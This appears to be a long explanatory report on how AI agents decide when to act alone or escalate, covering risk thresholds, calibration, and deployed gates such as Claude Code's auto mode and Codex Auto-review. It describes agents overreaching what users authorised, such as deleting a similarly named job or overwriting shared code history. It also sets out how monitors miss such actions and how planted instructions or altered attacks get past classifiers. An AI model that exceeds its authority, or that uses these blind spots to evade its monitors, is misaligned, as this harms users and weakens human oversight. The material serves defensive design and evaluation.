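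On 150 tasks with built-in dangers, CORA had a harm rate of 4.4 percent, higher than the 3.6 percent for AutoGLM, one of the phone agents tested without a gate. But CORA was much better at identifying when to intervene, with an F1 of 85 percent against 40 percent.

The conformal guarantees are also averages in another sense. They average over all the test sets that the shop might have drawn, so an unlucky shop can end up with a threshold that is too loose. Learn then Test covers the particular threshold that the shop deploys, except for the known risk δ. For an agent that will act thousands of times behind one threshold, that seems the more useful guarantee. (KnowNo used a stricter form of conformal prediction that also has this property.)

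### How many clean trials a threshold needs

The best possible test result is no errors at all. With k = 0 and δ at 5 percent, the bound from the binomial formula satisfies

(1 − b)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − b) ≈ −3. For small b, ln(1 − b) is close to −b, so b ≈ 3/n. After 300 clean trials, the shop can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 1 percent.

| Threshold | Allowed error rate | Trials needed with no errors | Trials needed with one error |
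|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 99.99% | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |

Only actions above the cut-off count as trials, so if a fifth of logged actions score that high, the shop needs 15,000 labelled actions to get 3,000 trials. An agent whose true error rate is half the allowed rate can still fail by bad luck, because it has only a 22 percent chance of completing all 3,000 without a mistake.

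Published tests of agents often include too few decisions to support strong conclusions. In *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (2026), an agent with a threshold of 0.5 made 251 decisions on its own and got 250 of them right. The observed error rate was 0.4 percent, but the upper bound on the true rate is about 1.9 percent, even if the decisions were independent. The paper describes these figures as outcomes, not guarantees. Raising the threshold to 0.95 cut the share of decisions that the agent made alone from 69 to 44 percent, but there were too few decisions to tell from the error counts whether the change was worthwhile.

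Conformal risk control seems to need fewer trials. If n trials produce no errors, its formula requires 1/(n + 1) to be at most the error limit α, so 99 error-free trials are enough for a 1 percent limit. It needs fewer trials because its guarantee is weaker and holds only on average over test sets.

The bound also depends on correct labels. If reviewers catch only a share d of the agent's errors, n approvals in a row support an upper bound of about 3/(d·n) on the error rate. At the 13.6 percent catch rate from Anthropic's experiment, 3,000 approvals in a row would support a bound of about 0.7 percent, compared with 0.1 percent if reviewers caught every error.

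The evidence is also expensive. A cost ratio of R requires 3R trials without an error. If checking each trial costs as much as a review, the total is 3R·c_e, three times the cost of the error that the threshold is meant to prevent. For a $50,000 payment and a $5 review, that means 30,000 checks at a total of $150,000. A company whose staff already approve every payment gets the labels at no extra cost, but at 50 payments a week it would need eleven and a half years to collect enough. For the $500 account deletion, 300 trials at 20 a month take 15 months.

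When the cost formula gives a threshold that a shop can't test, as it does for the $50,000 payment, it is better to keep requiring a person's approval or reduce how much the agent can lose. If the agent could pay only bills of up to $500 without approval, the shop would need 300 trials without an error, which would take six weeks at 50 payments a week.

### What an average hides

A limit on the overall error rate does not limit the error rate for each kind of case. A shop's agent could make ten mistakes in 1,000 actions and meet a 1 percent limit, even if all ten were among its 50 changes to suppliers' bank details.

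*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) shows the same problem inside a single tool call. Text from strangers may reasonably influence an email's body but should never determine its recipient. In the paper's data, fields such as recipients and payment accounts made up about 12 percent of all fields. A 1 percent limit on errors across all fields could therefore allow errors in about 8 percent of these sensitive fields, if they all fell there. In one benchmark, a gate with a 10 percent overall limit had an error rate of only 2.9 percent but let through every attacked field of this kind.

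Their remedy is a separate threshold for each kind of field. On recorded attacks against six models, this reduced the attacks' success rate from 6 percent, with a single threshold, to zero. But the share of tasks completed fell from 27 to 10 percent if the gate rejected suspicious calls, and from 35 to 25 percent if it restored the original values. Separate thresholds also leave less test data for each one. The researchers had only about 91 examples of passwords and other credentials, and a 1 percent limit needs about 300. They had to pool credentials with other high-risk fields, so the guarantee covers the pool as a whole, not credentials on their own.

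Thresholds can differ a lot between kinds of work. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) describes a gate that chooses between acting, asking and refusing. The threshold with the lowest combined rate of unsafe actions and needless questions was 0.78 for a high-risk identity service and 0.38 for a ticketing service. That comparison weighted both kinds of error equally. Errors in the identity service are surely more harmful, so the right thresholds are probably further apart.

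### When the cases change

All these guarantees assume that future cases come from the same source as the test cases. Lin and colleagues point out that the usual assumption that data points are independent generally fails for agents that act over many steps. Even for single actions, the customers, the model and the attackers can all change.

According to Rahman and colleagues, if a share s of the cases has changed, the error rate can rise by at most s. A gate that tested at 1 percent error could therefore reach 4 percent after 3 percent of the traffic changes. This limit is reassuring only if someone knows s, which an attacker would not disclose.

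Kotte tested large changes in the data by moving thresholds set on one dataset to another. The thresholds exceeded their error limit in 14 of 16 transfers where the model's overall error rate on the new data was above that limit. Attackers can cause a similar failure. In one test by Rahman and colleagues, the gate detected tampering partly by looking for text copied from an untrusted source. When the attacks no longer left an exact copy, a fixed threshold with a 2 percent limit let through 4.8 percent of them on average and 60 percent in the worst case. Resetting the threshold on the new attacks restored the guarantee and lowered the rate to 0.04 percent, but the score was no better at spotting attacks, so the gate also interfered with 84 percent of harmless fields.

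Old thresholds sometimes still work. The separate thresholds for each kind of field stayed within their error limit in all 24 combinations of model and unfamiliar tools that the researchers tried. But an organization can't tell beforehand whether its own old thresholds will stay within their limit.

A new model version is the most predictable change, and it restarts the count of clean trials. If the vendor updates the model every three months and the shop deletes 20 accounts a month, the shop never has more than 60 trials of the current version. Even with no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is 3/60, or 5 percent, which is too high for the 99 percent threshold that a $500 deletion needs. The shop could keep the old version for longer, or run the new one on past cases without letting it act, provided the records contain everything the agent would have seen.

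### Monitoring and re-testing

Some methods keep testing while the agent works. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) describes an algorithm that measures the evidence for each candidate threshold and updates that measure after every checked result. The agent acts only under a threshold with enough evidence. In Kotte's tests, a monitor of this general kind approved none of the 16 difficult transfers, and on easier data it approved 65 to 97 percent of answers. A cruder method, which slightly adjusts the threshold after each result, failed on the same 14 transfers as the fixed thresholds, though it helped a great deal when the change was gradual.

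Both continuous monitors require feedback on whether each answer was right, including answers the system held back. They suit an agent whose code is tested automatically. They are less useful for an agent that issues a shop's refunds, because if staff checked every refund, the shop wouldn't need a confidence threshold.

Feng and colleagues suggest a correction that needs no new labels. If the agent spends twice the share of its time in a banking app that it did in the test data, each test case from that app counts double. This works when only the mix of cases has changed. It doesn't help with an app missing from the test data, or with a familiar app where fraudsters have found a new trick.

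For most shops, the practical method is a random audit, in which staff check a small share of the actions the agent took alone. The shop should also watch for sudden changes in the share of cases above the threshold, which is easy to count, and test again whenever it changes the model, the tools or the kind of customer it serves. Until the new results are in, it can have staff approve the riskiest actions again.

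An audit works best against common errors. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions a week without review and staff check 50 of them. If the error rate jumps from 1 to 5 percent, staff will find two or three errors a week instead of one every two weeks, and they should soon notice the change. If it jumps from 0.01 to 0.1 percent, the agent will make about one error a week, and staff will take 20 weeks on average to find the first.

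## Long tasks and repeated errors

An agent that is right 99 percent of the time seems reliable when it issues a single refund, but much less so on a long task. Suppose the shop asks its agent to move the product catalogue to a new website. The task takes 100 steps, and one wrong step ruins the result. If each step is 99 percent likely to be right and the steps are independent, the agent has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, chance of success.

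| Steps in the run | Success rate if each step is 99% reliable | Step reliability needed for a 99% reliable run |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99.9% |
| 50 | 61% | 99.98% |
| 100 | 37% | 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 99.999% |

Dividing the run's tolerable failure rate of 1 percent by the number of steps, then subtracting the result from 100 percent, gives a close estimate of the last column. Few organizations could test an agent to the standard that a 100-step run needs, because showing 99.99 percent reliability takes about 30,000 trials without an error.

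A hundred separate refunds don't have this problem. Each wrong refund costs $40 whatever happens to the others, so the right threshold for one refund is also right for a hundred. In a single long task, the usual formula can be too strict because it counts the loss of the whole job at every step, though the shop can lose the job only once. Suppose a failed move costs the shop $600 and reviewing a step costs $5. Treating every step as a separate $600 risk gives a threshold of 99.2 percent, so the gate escalates all 100 steps, which costs $500. With no reviews, the run fails 63 percent of the time and costs $380 on average. A single $50 check before the new website goes live would be better than either policy, if staff can still correct any errors they find.

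These figures also assume that the agent never recovers from a mistake. If it notices and repairs nine mistakes in ten, its effective error rate falls to 0.1 percent per step, and it completes the job about 90 percent of the time.

### Steps that fail together

Steps in the same run are rarely independent. An agent that misreads the old catalogue's layout at step 3 may get many later steps wrong for the same reason.

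Suppose the agent does 100 runs of 100 steps, and 100 of the 10,000 steps are wrong. Every run fails if each contains one error, but 99 runs succeed if all the errors fall in a single run. A confidence of 99 percent in each step is perfectly calibrated in both cases, because calibration depends only on how many steps are wrong.

Lin and colleagues use a fair coin to prove that calibrated confidence in each step doesn't guarantee calibrated confidence in the whole run. In one version of their two-step example, both steps succeed on heads and fail on tails, so the run succeeds half the time. In the other, the first step succeeds only on heads and the second only on tails, so the run never succeeds. A confidence of one half is calibrated for each step in both versions. Multiplying the two confidences gives one quarter, which is too low for the first version and too high for the second.

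For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂, the chance that both succeed is

p₁p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1 − p₁))·√(p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With the coin, ρ is 1 in the first version and −1 in the second, and the formula gives one half and zero. Two steps that are each 90 percent reliable both succeed 81 percent of the time if they are independent, 85.5 percent if ρ is 0.5, and 90 percent if they always fail together.

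Multiplying the steps' chances of success gives the exact chance that a run succeeds, provided each step's chance assumes that every earlier step succeeded. An agent's confidence in a step usually differs from that chance, partly because the agent may not know that an earlier step went wrong.

When errors cluster in the same runs, multiplying the steps' true success rates underestimates how often runs succeed. So if the product of an agent's stated confidences is far too high, that suggests overconfidence in the individual steps. Even slight overconfidence in each step produces a large error over a long run. If an agent states 99 percent confidence for steps that are right 98 percent of the time, and the steps are independent, the product gives a 37 percent success rate for 100-step runs, but the actual rate is 13 percent. When Lin and colleagues multiplied a model's confidence over chains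 of four questions, calibration errors of 16 to 20 points for single answers became errors of 36 to 53 points for whole chains.

Limits on the error rate per step also become less useful as tasks get longer. If an operator limits errors to 1 percent per step but doesn't know how the steps depend on each other, it can guarantee only that at most 20 percent of 20-step runs will contain an error. For 100-step runs, that limit rises to 100 percent, which guarantees nothing.

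### Confidence over fifty steps

Lin and colleagues also tested four models on real runs. Two answered questions by searching documents, in up to 6 steps, and two did simulated household chores, in up to 50. At each step, the model output a probability that it would eventually complete the task. The last two columns show how many percentage points higher this probability was than the success rate of the runs still going at that stage.

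| Model | Task | Runs that succeeded | Gap early in runs | Gap late in runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Questions | 66% | −10 | +29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Questions | 72% | +25 | +61 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Chores | 51% | −12 | +42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Chores | 32% | +30 | +83 |

All four models were badly overconfident late in their runs, though Gemini's late figure is based on only 13 estimates. Averaging over all steps hides this. Qwen2.5-32B's overall calibration error was 12.5 points, but the model was underconfident early on and overconfident by a much larger margin later. Recalibrating on all the steps together reduced the overall error to less than 3 points but left the late errors almost unchanged. A team that recalibrates this way could conclude that its agent's confidence is sound when the agent is still overconfident late in its longest runs.

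The researchers compared each model's stated confidence with a baseline that used only the number of steps the agent had taken. On the chores, the baseline was much better at separating runs that would succeed from runs that would fail. For Qwen3.5-9B, the baseline's AUROC was 0.76, compared with 0.53 for stated confidence. For Llama, the figures were 0.77 and 0.29, so Llama tended to be more confident in the runs that failed. On the questions, Gemini's stated confidence beat the baseline, while for Qwen2.5-32B the two were too close to rank.

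Step count is a good signal of failure on chores because failing agents continue until they reach the step limit. Runs of the easiest type of chore averaged 16 steps and succeeded 97 percent of the time, while runs of the hardest type averaged 46 steps and succeeded 14 percent of the time. A company whose successful runs nearly always finish within 30 steps could have the agent escalate at step 31.

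The evidence on long runs comes from two small open models, so stronger agents may behave differently. For example, the frontier models that Kaddour and colleagues tested became less confident as the work went on.

In chore runs with a wrong move, the first one came about a third of the way through for Qwen3.5-9B and a fifth of the way through for Llama, and both models were about 85 percent confident in it. The agent later got back to where it had been in roughly six in ten of these runs, but it completed the task in only about one in ten. Lin and colleagues blame the steps it spent undoing the damage. Harder tasks probably also produce more wrong moves, so the mistake may not explain every failure.

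### Scoring the whole run

A model trained on past runs can estimate an agent's chance of success, instead of multiplying the confidence in each step. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, compute 48 statistics from the token probabilities in a run. These statistics cover how confidence changes between steps, how much it varies within a step, the first and last steps, and the length of the run. A simple linear model, trained on runs with known outcomes, combines them into one probability of success.

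On very hard exam questions, this method cut the calibration error to 3 points, compared with 66 for stated confidence. AUROC rose only from 0.61 to 0.64, so the method had mostly learned that the agent usually fails. AUROC improved more on science questions (0.59 to 0.71) and simple factual ones (0.66 to 0.75).

The method needs token probabilities, which many vendors don't provide, and it can fail on unfamiliar work. A model trained on simple factual questions did as well on two-part questions as one trained on them. But one trained on multiple-choice exams had a calibration error of 50 points on the very hard exam. A model trained on seven kinds of task at once did better. On an eighth kind, research with tools, its calibration error was 12 points, slightly lower than that of a model trained on that kind of task, though its ranking was slightly worse.

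Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, used five models on simulated customer service and other tool-based tasks to compare three ways of scoring a run. They combined token probabilities across turns, asked the model to judge its own transcript, or had the agent repeat the task three times and measured how well the runs agreed.

None of these worked in every setting. Of 240 results for token probabilities, 91 were worse than chance. With Qwen3.5-9B on telecom support, averaging one token-probability score over all turns gave an AUROC of 0.73, while taking it from the first turn gave 0.23. Self-assessment, which also takes little compute, was better in most settings, and repeated runs were often better still. When the researchers picked the best score of each kind for each model and task, self-assessment averaged 0.69 and agreement between the actions in repeated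 runs averaged 0.71. A team that had to choose a score in advance would probably do worse.

Repeating a run also requires a safe copy of the shop's systems, since three more real attempts could send three more refunds. Bouchard and Chauhan's scores all describe finished runs, so they could help staff decide which completed catalogues to inspect, but not whether to allow step 12. Bouchard and Chauhan warn against using any of the scores as a safety gate without first testing it on the same model and task.

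### Handing over partway through

A gate that acts during a run can use only what has happened so far. *Learn then Bet* (2026) trains a monitor on complete runs but bases each decision about whether to intervene only on the steps already taken.

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) works out when a small model should hand a question to a stronger one while it is still writing the answer. The small model keeps an estimate, B, of the chance that its answer will be right. After each new token, it uses Bayes' theorem to update B from evidence such as how uncertain it was about what to write next. If B starts at 60 percent, the odds are 3 to 2. A hesitation that is twice as common in wrong answers as in right ones changes the odds to 3 to 4, so B falls to 43 percent.

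If the small model had to choose at once between handing over and finishing alone, it should hand over when

B < q − c_e/c_w + k/c_w

where q is the stronger model's chance of being right, c_e the cost of the handover, c_w the cost of a wrong answer and k the cost of writing the rest. When the helper is perfect and nothing remains to write, the right-hand side is the familiar 1 − 1/R.

But the model can also wait for more evidence. In a simulation, Shaikh set q at 90 percent and the penalty for a handover at 15 percent of the penalty for an error. The best policy kept its threshold between 2 and 8 percent while the answer was in progress, then raised it to 75 percent at the end. It handed over 40 percent of questions, and 96 percent of the final answers were right. The rule that ignores waiting handed over 68 percent, many of them at the first token, and got 93 percent right. Waiting does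 little harm in this setting because writing another word changes nothing outside the model. An agent whose next step would wipe a database can't safely take that step to gather more evidence.

Shaikh also tested two coding models on 257 short programming tasks, using a simpler version of the method with one fixed threshold. The small model solved 62 percent of the tasks alone, and the larger one solved 81 percent. When the small model could hand a task to the larger one partway through, they solved 75 percent and together generated slightly fewer tokens than the small model did alone. Letting the small model finish every answer before deciding which tasks to hand over gave the same success rate but used about 40 percent more tokens. Token counts overstate the savings, because each token from the larger model takes more computation.

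The estimate of success was no better than chance at the start of an answer, with an AUROC of 0.51, and rose to 0.76 by the end. An early handover saves more work but rests on weaker evidence. The method also cannot catch errors the small model makes with high confidence. When Shaikh made 30 percent of the failing cases look like successes in another simulation, accuracy fell from 95 to 86 percent and requests for help became less frequent.

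These tests cover single answers, not runs in which an agent uses tools. The same calculation could apply to an agent's steps, but the thresholds and savings might not carry over.

### When an interruption helps

Interrupting a run is justified only if it improves the outcome, so a high chance of failure isn't enough reason on its own. Lin and colleagues define the advantage of intervening as the expected value of the result if someone intervenes, minus its expected value if the run continues.

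Suppose the catalogue move has a 60 percent chance of failing, a failure would cost $600, and a staff check costs $50. Before the agent deletes the old website, staff can correct any mistake, so the check saves $360 on average, well above its cost. Suppose that after the deletion they could recover only $60 of the loss. The check then saves $36 on average, less than it costs. A gate based only on the chance of failure would treat the two moments alike, because that chance is 60 percent at both.

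In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) compared two monitors on simulated household chores. They replayed runs up to a certain point and tried alternative actions from there. They then trained both monitors with the same inputs, one to predict failure and the other to predict how much intervening would help. The average loss relative to the best choice was 0.51 with the first monitor and 0.09 with the second. The gain was small on two sets of reasoning problems.

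Intervening can also do harm. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) reports that when an AI critic corrected agents in the middle of a run, agents that usually succeed consistently performed worse, in some cases drastically. For agents that often fail, the corrections raised the success rate by only about 1 to 3 points, even with an ideal critic.

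Interruptions can help an agent that often fails but hurt one that usually succeeds. Suppose, using invented figures, that they rescue 20 percent of the runs that would have failed and spoil 5 percent of those that would have succeeded. An agent that succeeds half the time gains 10 percentage points and loses 2.5, while one that succeeds 90 percent of the time gains 2 and loses 4.5. A person may be less disruptive than an AI critic, especially if she only approves or refuses the next step, but an operator should measure both effects on a sample of runs.

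The same paper advises against intervening in the first few steps. Although the fatal mistakes in the household chores often came early, an early mistake is hard to recognize at the time, as Shaikh's results also suggest, so frequent early checks would mostly interrupt good runs. Asking is usually better just before the first irreversible step, when the most evidence is available and all the options are still open. Bhatia and Neuman's flat-hunting assistant should have raised the bank-history problem before it paid the deposit.

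The developer can often postpone the steps that could do harm. If the agent builds the new catalogue in a private copy, 97 of the 100 steps may be harmless, and staff can inspect the finished copy before the agent makes it public, redirects customers and deletes the old site. The inspection still needs a good reviewer, who has to find one wrong price in a whole catalogue.

### Many copies of one agent

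A mistake can also repeat across separate runs, because a vendor may sell the same agent to a thousand shops. Lin and colleagues warn that agents with shared training may make the same errors, so agreement between them can be weak evidence that they are right.

Suppose each of 1,000 copies of an agent issues one $40 refund with a calibrated confidence of 99 percent. If their errors are independent, about 10 refunds are wrong, and the number is rarely above 20. If the copies are always right or wrong together, there is a 1 percent chance that all 1,000 refunds are wrong, for a loss of $40,000. The average loss is $400 in both cases, but only the second carries a realistic risk of losing the full amount.

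Real agents probably fall somewhere in between. For n decisions with error rate e and a correlation of ρ between any two errors, the variance of the number of errors is

n·e·(1 − e)·(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Even a modest correlation between errors makes their total much harder to predict. With 1,000 decisions and an error rate of 1 percent, the standard deviation of the total is about 3 errors if the correlation ρ is zero and 32 if ρ is 0.1.

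Correlated errors make test results less informative. With a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 decisions provide about as much information about the error rate as 10 independent ones. If every copy of an agent relies on the same returns policy, a vendor might see thousands of successful refunds and still learn little about what will happen when the policy changes.

Confidence thresholds can't stop copies of an agent from all making the same mistake, because each copy sees only its own case and may be equally sure it is right. A limit on how many actions of one type all the copies together can take in an hour would at least cap the damage. Introducing a new version in a few shops first would let the vendor find some shared errors before they spread.

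### One user's risk or everyone's

How cautious an agent should be also depends on whose risk counts. An artificial agent makes decisions on people's behalf, so someone has to decide whether it acts for the individual user or for those who control many agents at once, such as designers and regulators. Thoma calls this the moral proxy problem in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*.

In one of Thoma's cases, a rescue centre can save one person for certain or take a 50 percent chance of saving three. Many people would choose the certain rescue, and Thoma finds that neither irrational nor immoral. But the cautious choice looks unreasonable for a designer setting the policy for 100 such emergencies, because it saves 100 people, while the risky policy saves 150 on average and has less than a 0.5 percent chance of saving fewer than 100.

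The same conflict can arise over a confidence threshold. Suppose an assistant pays bills for 100,000 freelancers. It is 99.9 percent sure of each $5,000 payment, and asking a freelancer first costs $10 of her time. R is 500, so the threshold is 99.8 percent, and the assistant should pay without asking. A freelancer might still prefer to spend $10 to avoid a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $5,000. If she prefers this because the loss would leave her unable to pay her rent, the formula can account for it with an error cost higher than $5,000. Thoma's question concerns people who remain cautious even after the costs reflect everything they value.

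For the vendor, asking everyone costs $1 million, while paying without asking loses about $500,000. If errors are independent, the loss will almost certainly be close to $500,000, so the vendor has little reason to be more cautious than the formula implies.

Thoma sees a case for each side. Reasonable people differ in how much risk they accept, which favours letting users choose, and it seems unfair to blame a user for a gamble she would have refused. But designers decide thousands of cases at once, and if they build in each user's caution, the total result will almost certainly be worse. Thoma argues that the two perspectives can't simply be combined, because they sometimes require different actions.

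When only money is at stake, compensation can ease the conflict. The vendor could charge each freelancer a little over $5 and repay the 100 or so who lose $5,000, which would leave everyone better off than if the assistant had asked. No one can compensate the person whom the rescue centre could certainly have saved. The conflict is also weaker for a shop that issues thousands of small refunds a year, because the gains and losses average out for the shop itself.

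The argument from totals assumes that outcomes are independent, as Thoma states. If one misjudgment affected all 100 emergencies, the risky policy would save either 300 people or nobody, with equal probability, and the designer would have the same reason for caution as a person facing a single case. For the bill-paying assistant, a correlation of 0.1 between errors raises the standard deviation of the total loss from about $50,000 to about $5 million. The vendor might then need to be more cautious than its users, because it could go bankrupt and leave nobody to compensate them.

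The right policy may therefore differ between payments that look equally safe. An invoice with a smudged total is likely to mislead only one copy of the assistant. A forged notice that a national electricity company has changed its bank details could mislead every copy on the same morning, so the vendor has good reason to require a human check even when the assistant is 99.9 percent confident.

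## How deployed agents gate their actions

The gates in today's leading coding agents make little or no use of the agent's own confidence. They depend on the type of action, the harm it could do and whether the user asked for it. A second model often makes that judgment and gives it in words or categories instead of probabilities.

### Auto mode in Claude Code

Auto mode is the automated check that now approves or blocks most actions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Tools that only read files or search text skip this check and always run, because they can't change anything. Claude can also edit files inside the project folder without a check, because programmers keep earlier versions of those files and can undo the edits.

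Users can add rules that always allow certain commands. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written such a rule. Many of these rules allow any Python program to run, and a Python program can do almost anything, so auto mode does not apply the broadest rules. It still applies rules that block an action or require a person's approval, and according to Anthropic, these take effect before the automated check. A team can therefore require approval for every change to its live website, even changes the check would allow.

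Everything else, including most commands, web requests, and changes to files outside the project, goes to a classifier, a second language model that allows or blocks the action. The classifier first answers with a single word, under instructions to block when in doubt. If the answer is "allow", the action runs. If it is "block", the classifier reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step, and gives a final answer.

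The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the files and web pages it has read. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action, and the files and web pages because an attacker may have planted instructions in them. But if the agent proposes canceling "job abc123", the classifier can't check whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up. The classifier got worse at catching overreach when Anthropic included the missing text. When Anthropic gave the classifier only the proposed actions, it missed fewer dangerous ones but blocked some that users had plainly requested.

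More than twenty default rules describe what to block, such as deleting cloud storage in bulk or turning off security logs. The classifier also interprets the user's permission narrowly. In one incident at Anthropic, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Auto mode would block that deletion because the job might belong to someone else.

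After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task, usually without interrupting the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If no user is present, it stops.

Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve some actions, even if the user asks for them. The main example is sending code or passwords to an outside destination. Users who want to do that have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. But the classifier could still approve one of these actions if it fails to recognize it.

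### What the error rates show

Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026. The harmless actions came from its employees' ordinary work. The overreaching actions were also real, and an employee had refused them or someone had flagged them later. The data leaks were artificial.

| | Harmless actions blocked (of 10,000) | Overreaching actions missed (of 52) | Data leaks missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
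| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 17 percent miss rate is a rough estimate because it comes from only 52 overreaching actions, of which the classifier missed about 9. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 8 to 30 percent, but it doesn't account for the fact that the sample includes only actions somebody noticed. The classifier may be worse at catching actions that people also overlook, in which case the true miss rate would be higher.

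In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had authorized the action. For example, a user says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to shared code), and the agent overwrites the code's shared history, which the request didn't cover. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix that was worth its side effects.

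The error rates also help explain the limit of three blocks in a row. If wrong blocks were independent, a rate of 0.4 percent would produce three in a row about once in 16 million tries. The limit will therefore mostly catch an agent that keeps trying to do something it shouldn't, or a classifier that repeatedly misreads the same request.

Anthropic doesn't state how much worse it considers a miss (an overreaching action that gets through) than a wrong block, but its choice of a two-stage classifier implies a range. If one action in 1,000 is overreaching, adding the second stage prevents about 81 wrong blocks per 1,000 actions and causes about 0.1 more misses. This is worthwhile only if a miss is less than about 780 times as bad as a wrong block. Compared with using no classifier, the two stages together cause about 4 wrong blocks and stop 0.83 overreaching actions per 1,000, which is worthwhile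 only if a miss is more than about 5 times as bad as a wrong block.

The range from 5 to 780 depends on the share of actions that are overreaching, which Anthropic hasn't published. If one action in 10,000 is overreaching, the range becomes about 50 to 7,800. Neither range gives R, because R compares an error with a human review, while a wrong block usually only makes the agent try again.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, later tested the classifier by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12 percent of the attacks at first and 7 percent after Anthropic improved it. Part of the second test used attacks that Anthropic had never seen, so the improvement didn't come only from memorizing Apollo's examples. The 7 percent doesn't predict the miss rate in ordinary use, because Apollo built the attacks to find weaknesses.

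### The comparison of real sessions

Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers compared the classifier with people in a staged setting. The company also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model rated the harm in each session from 0 to 10, and separately rated how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A harm score of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a live database.

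Among flagged sessions in which users approved actions themselves, 6.3 percent contained harm with a severity of at least 7 that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of flagged sessions in auto mode. Auto mode also had a lower rate at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

Auto mode was optional at the time, and these users were not randomly assigned to it. Those who turned it on may have been more experienced, or may have avoided it for their riskiest work. The sessions also came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data.

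The comparison is also limited because both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 10 of them seriously harmful. If the safety systems flagged 159 manual sessions and 417 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3 and 2.4 percent even though the two modes were equally safe. This could happen if the systems often flag sessions in which the classifier has just blocked a dangerous command. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode, so readers can't check. The result fits the tester study and may well be right, but on its own it is weak evidence that auto mode prevents harm.

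### OpenAI's rules for Codex

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, needs approval for actions outside a set boundary, rather than for tools on a list. By default, it runs in a sandbox, a restricted part of the computer where it can usually change only the files in its working folder. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that the operating system enforces this limit and that network access is off.

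Since April 2026, users have been able to hand those approvals to a separate reviewing agent through a feature called Auto-review. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the reviewer approves an action if the risk is low, or if the risk is high but the user has given enough authorization. *Guardian Output Schema and Enterprise Compliance Audit Trails in Codex CLI* (2026), a practitioner's guide, lists the reviewer's outputs as a decision, a risk level from "low" to "critical", a level of user authorization from "unknown" to "high", and a written reason, none of which is a probability that the action is right.

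Most actions never reach the reviewer. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative count from OpenAI's own use.

| Stage | Actions |
|---|---|
| Proposed by Codex | 10,000 |
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Approved by the reviewer | 713 |
| Denied, after which Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| Denied, after which Codex stopped and asked the user | 3 |

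Coverage was therefore 99.97 percent. Under the older rules, a person would have had to approve all 720 boundary-crossing actions. If Auto-review's 7 denials were right and it missed nothing, people would have done about 103 reviews for each action worth stopping. Even with a perfect human reviewer, manual approval would be worthwhile only if the average error cost more than about 103 reviews. The cost ratio behind Auto-review can't be calculated from these counts, because nobody knows how many of the 713 approved actions were mistakes.

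In tests with artificial cases, the reviewer denied 90.3 percent of overreaching actions. Anthropic's 83 percent for auto mode came from real cases, so the two rates are not directly comparable. Trębacz and colleagues also report that testers sometimes tricked the reviewer into approving commands, and they warn against treating the reviewer as a security guarantee.

OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a reviewer that receives more information than Anthropic's classifier, including the agent's visible messages and relevant tool results, but not its hidden reasoning. The reviewer can therefore check where a job number came from, but it can also be exposed to an attacker's text. Codex stops after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. A user can overrule a denial for one further attempt at that exact action, but the reviewer may still refuse if the policy forbids it.

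Auto-review doesn't check actions inside the sandbox, so an agent could ruin the files in its own working folder without review. It also leaves one kind of approval to the user, who must still grant Codex access to another program before Codex can operate it on the user's screen.

Anthropic paid an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to compare the two products' resistance to planted instructions. The testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against Claude in auto mode, while 5.83 percent succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review. Without a reviewer, the rates were 0.09 percent for Claude and 19.03 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Auto-review stopped about 70 percent of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, but auto mode had almost none to stop, so the test is much better evidence about the models than about their gates. OpenAI had released a newer version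 of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

Zero successes in 720 attempts is weaker evidence than it seems, because ten runs of the same scenario will tend to have the same outcome. If all the attempts were independent, the upper limit on the success rate would be 3/720, or about 0.4 percent. If the runs of each scenario always had the same outcome, only the 72 scenarios would count, and the limit would be about 4 percent.

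### Amazon's tiers

AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, advises developers to sort actions by impact and reversibility before the agent runs. Its *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* has three tiers. The last column shows how the tiers apply to the shop.

| Tier | Kind of action | Rule | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Low risk and reversible | The agent acts | Answering a question about returns |
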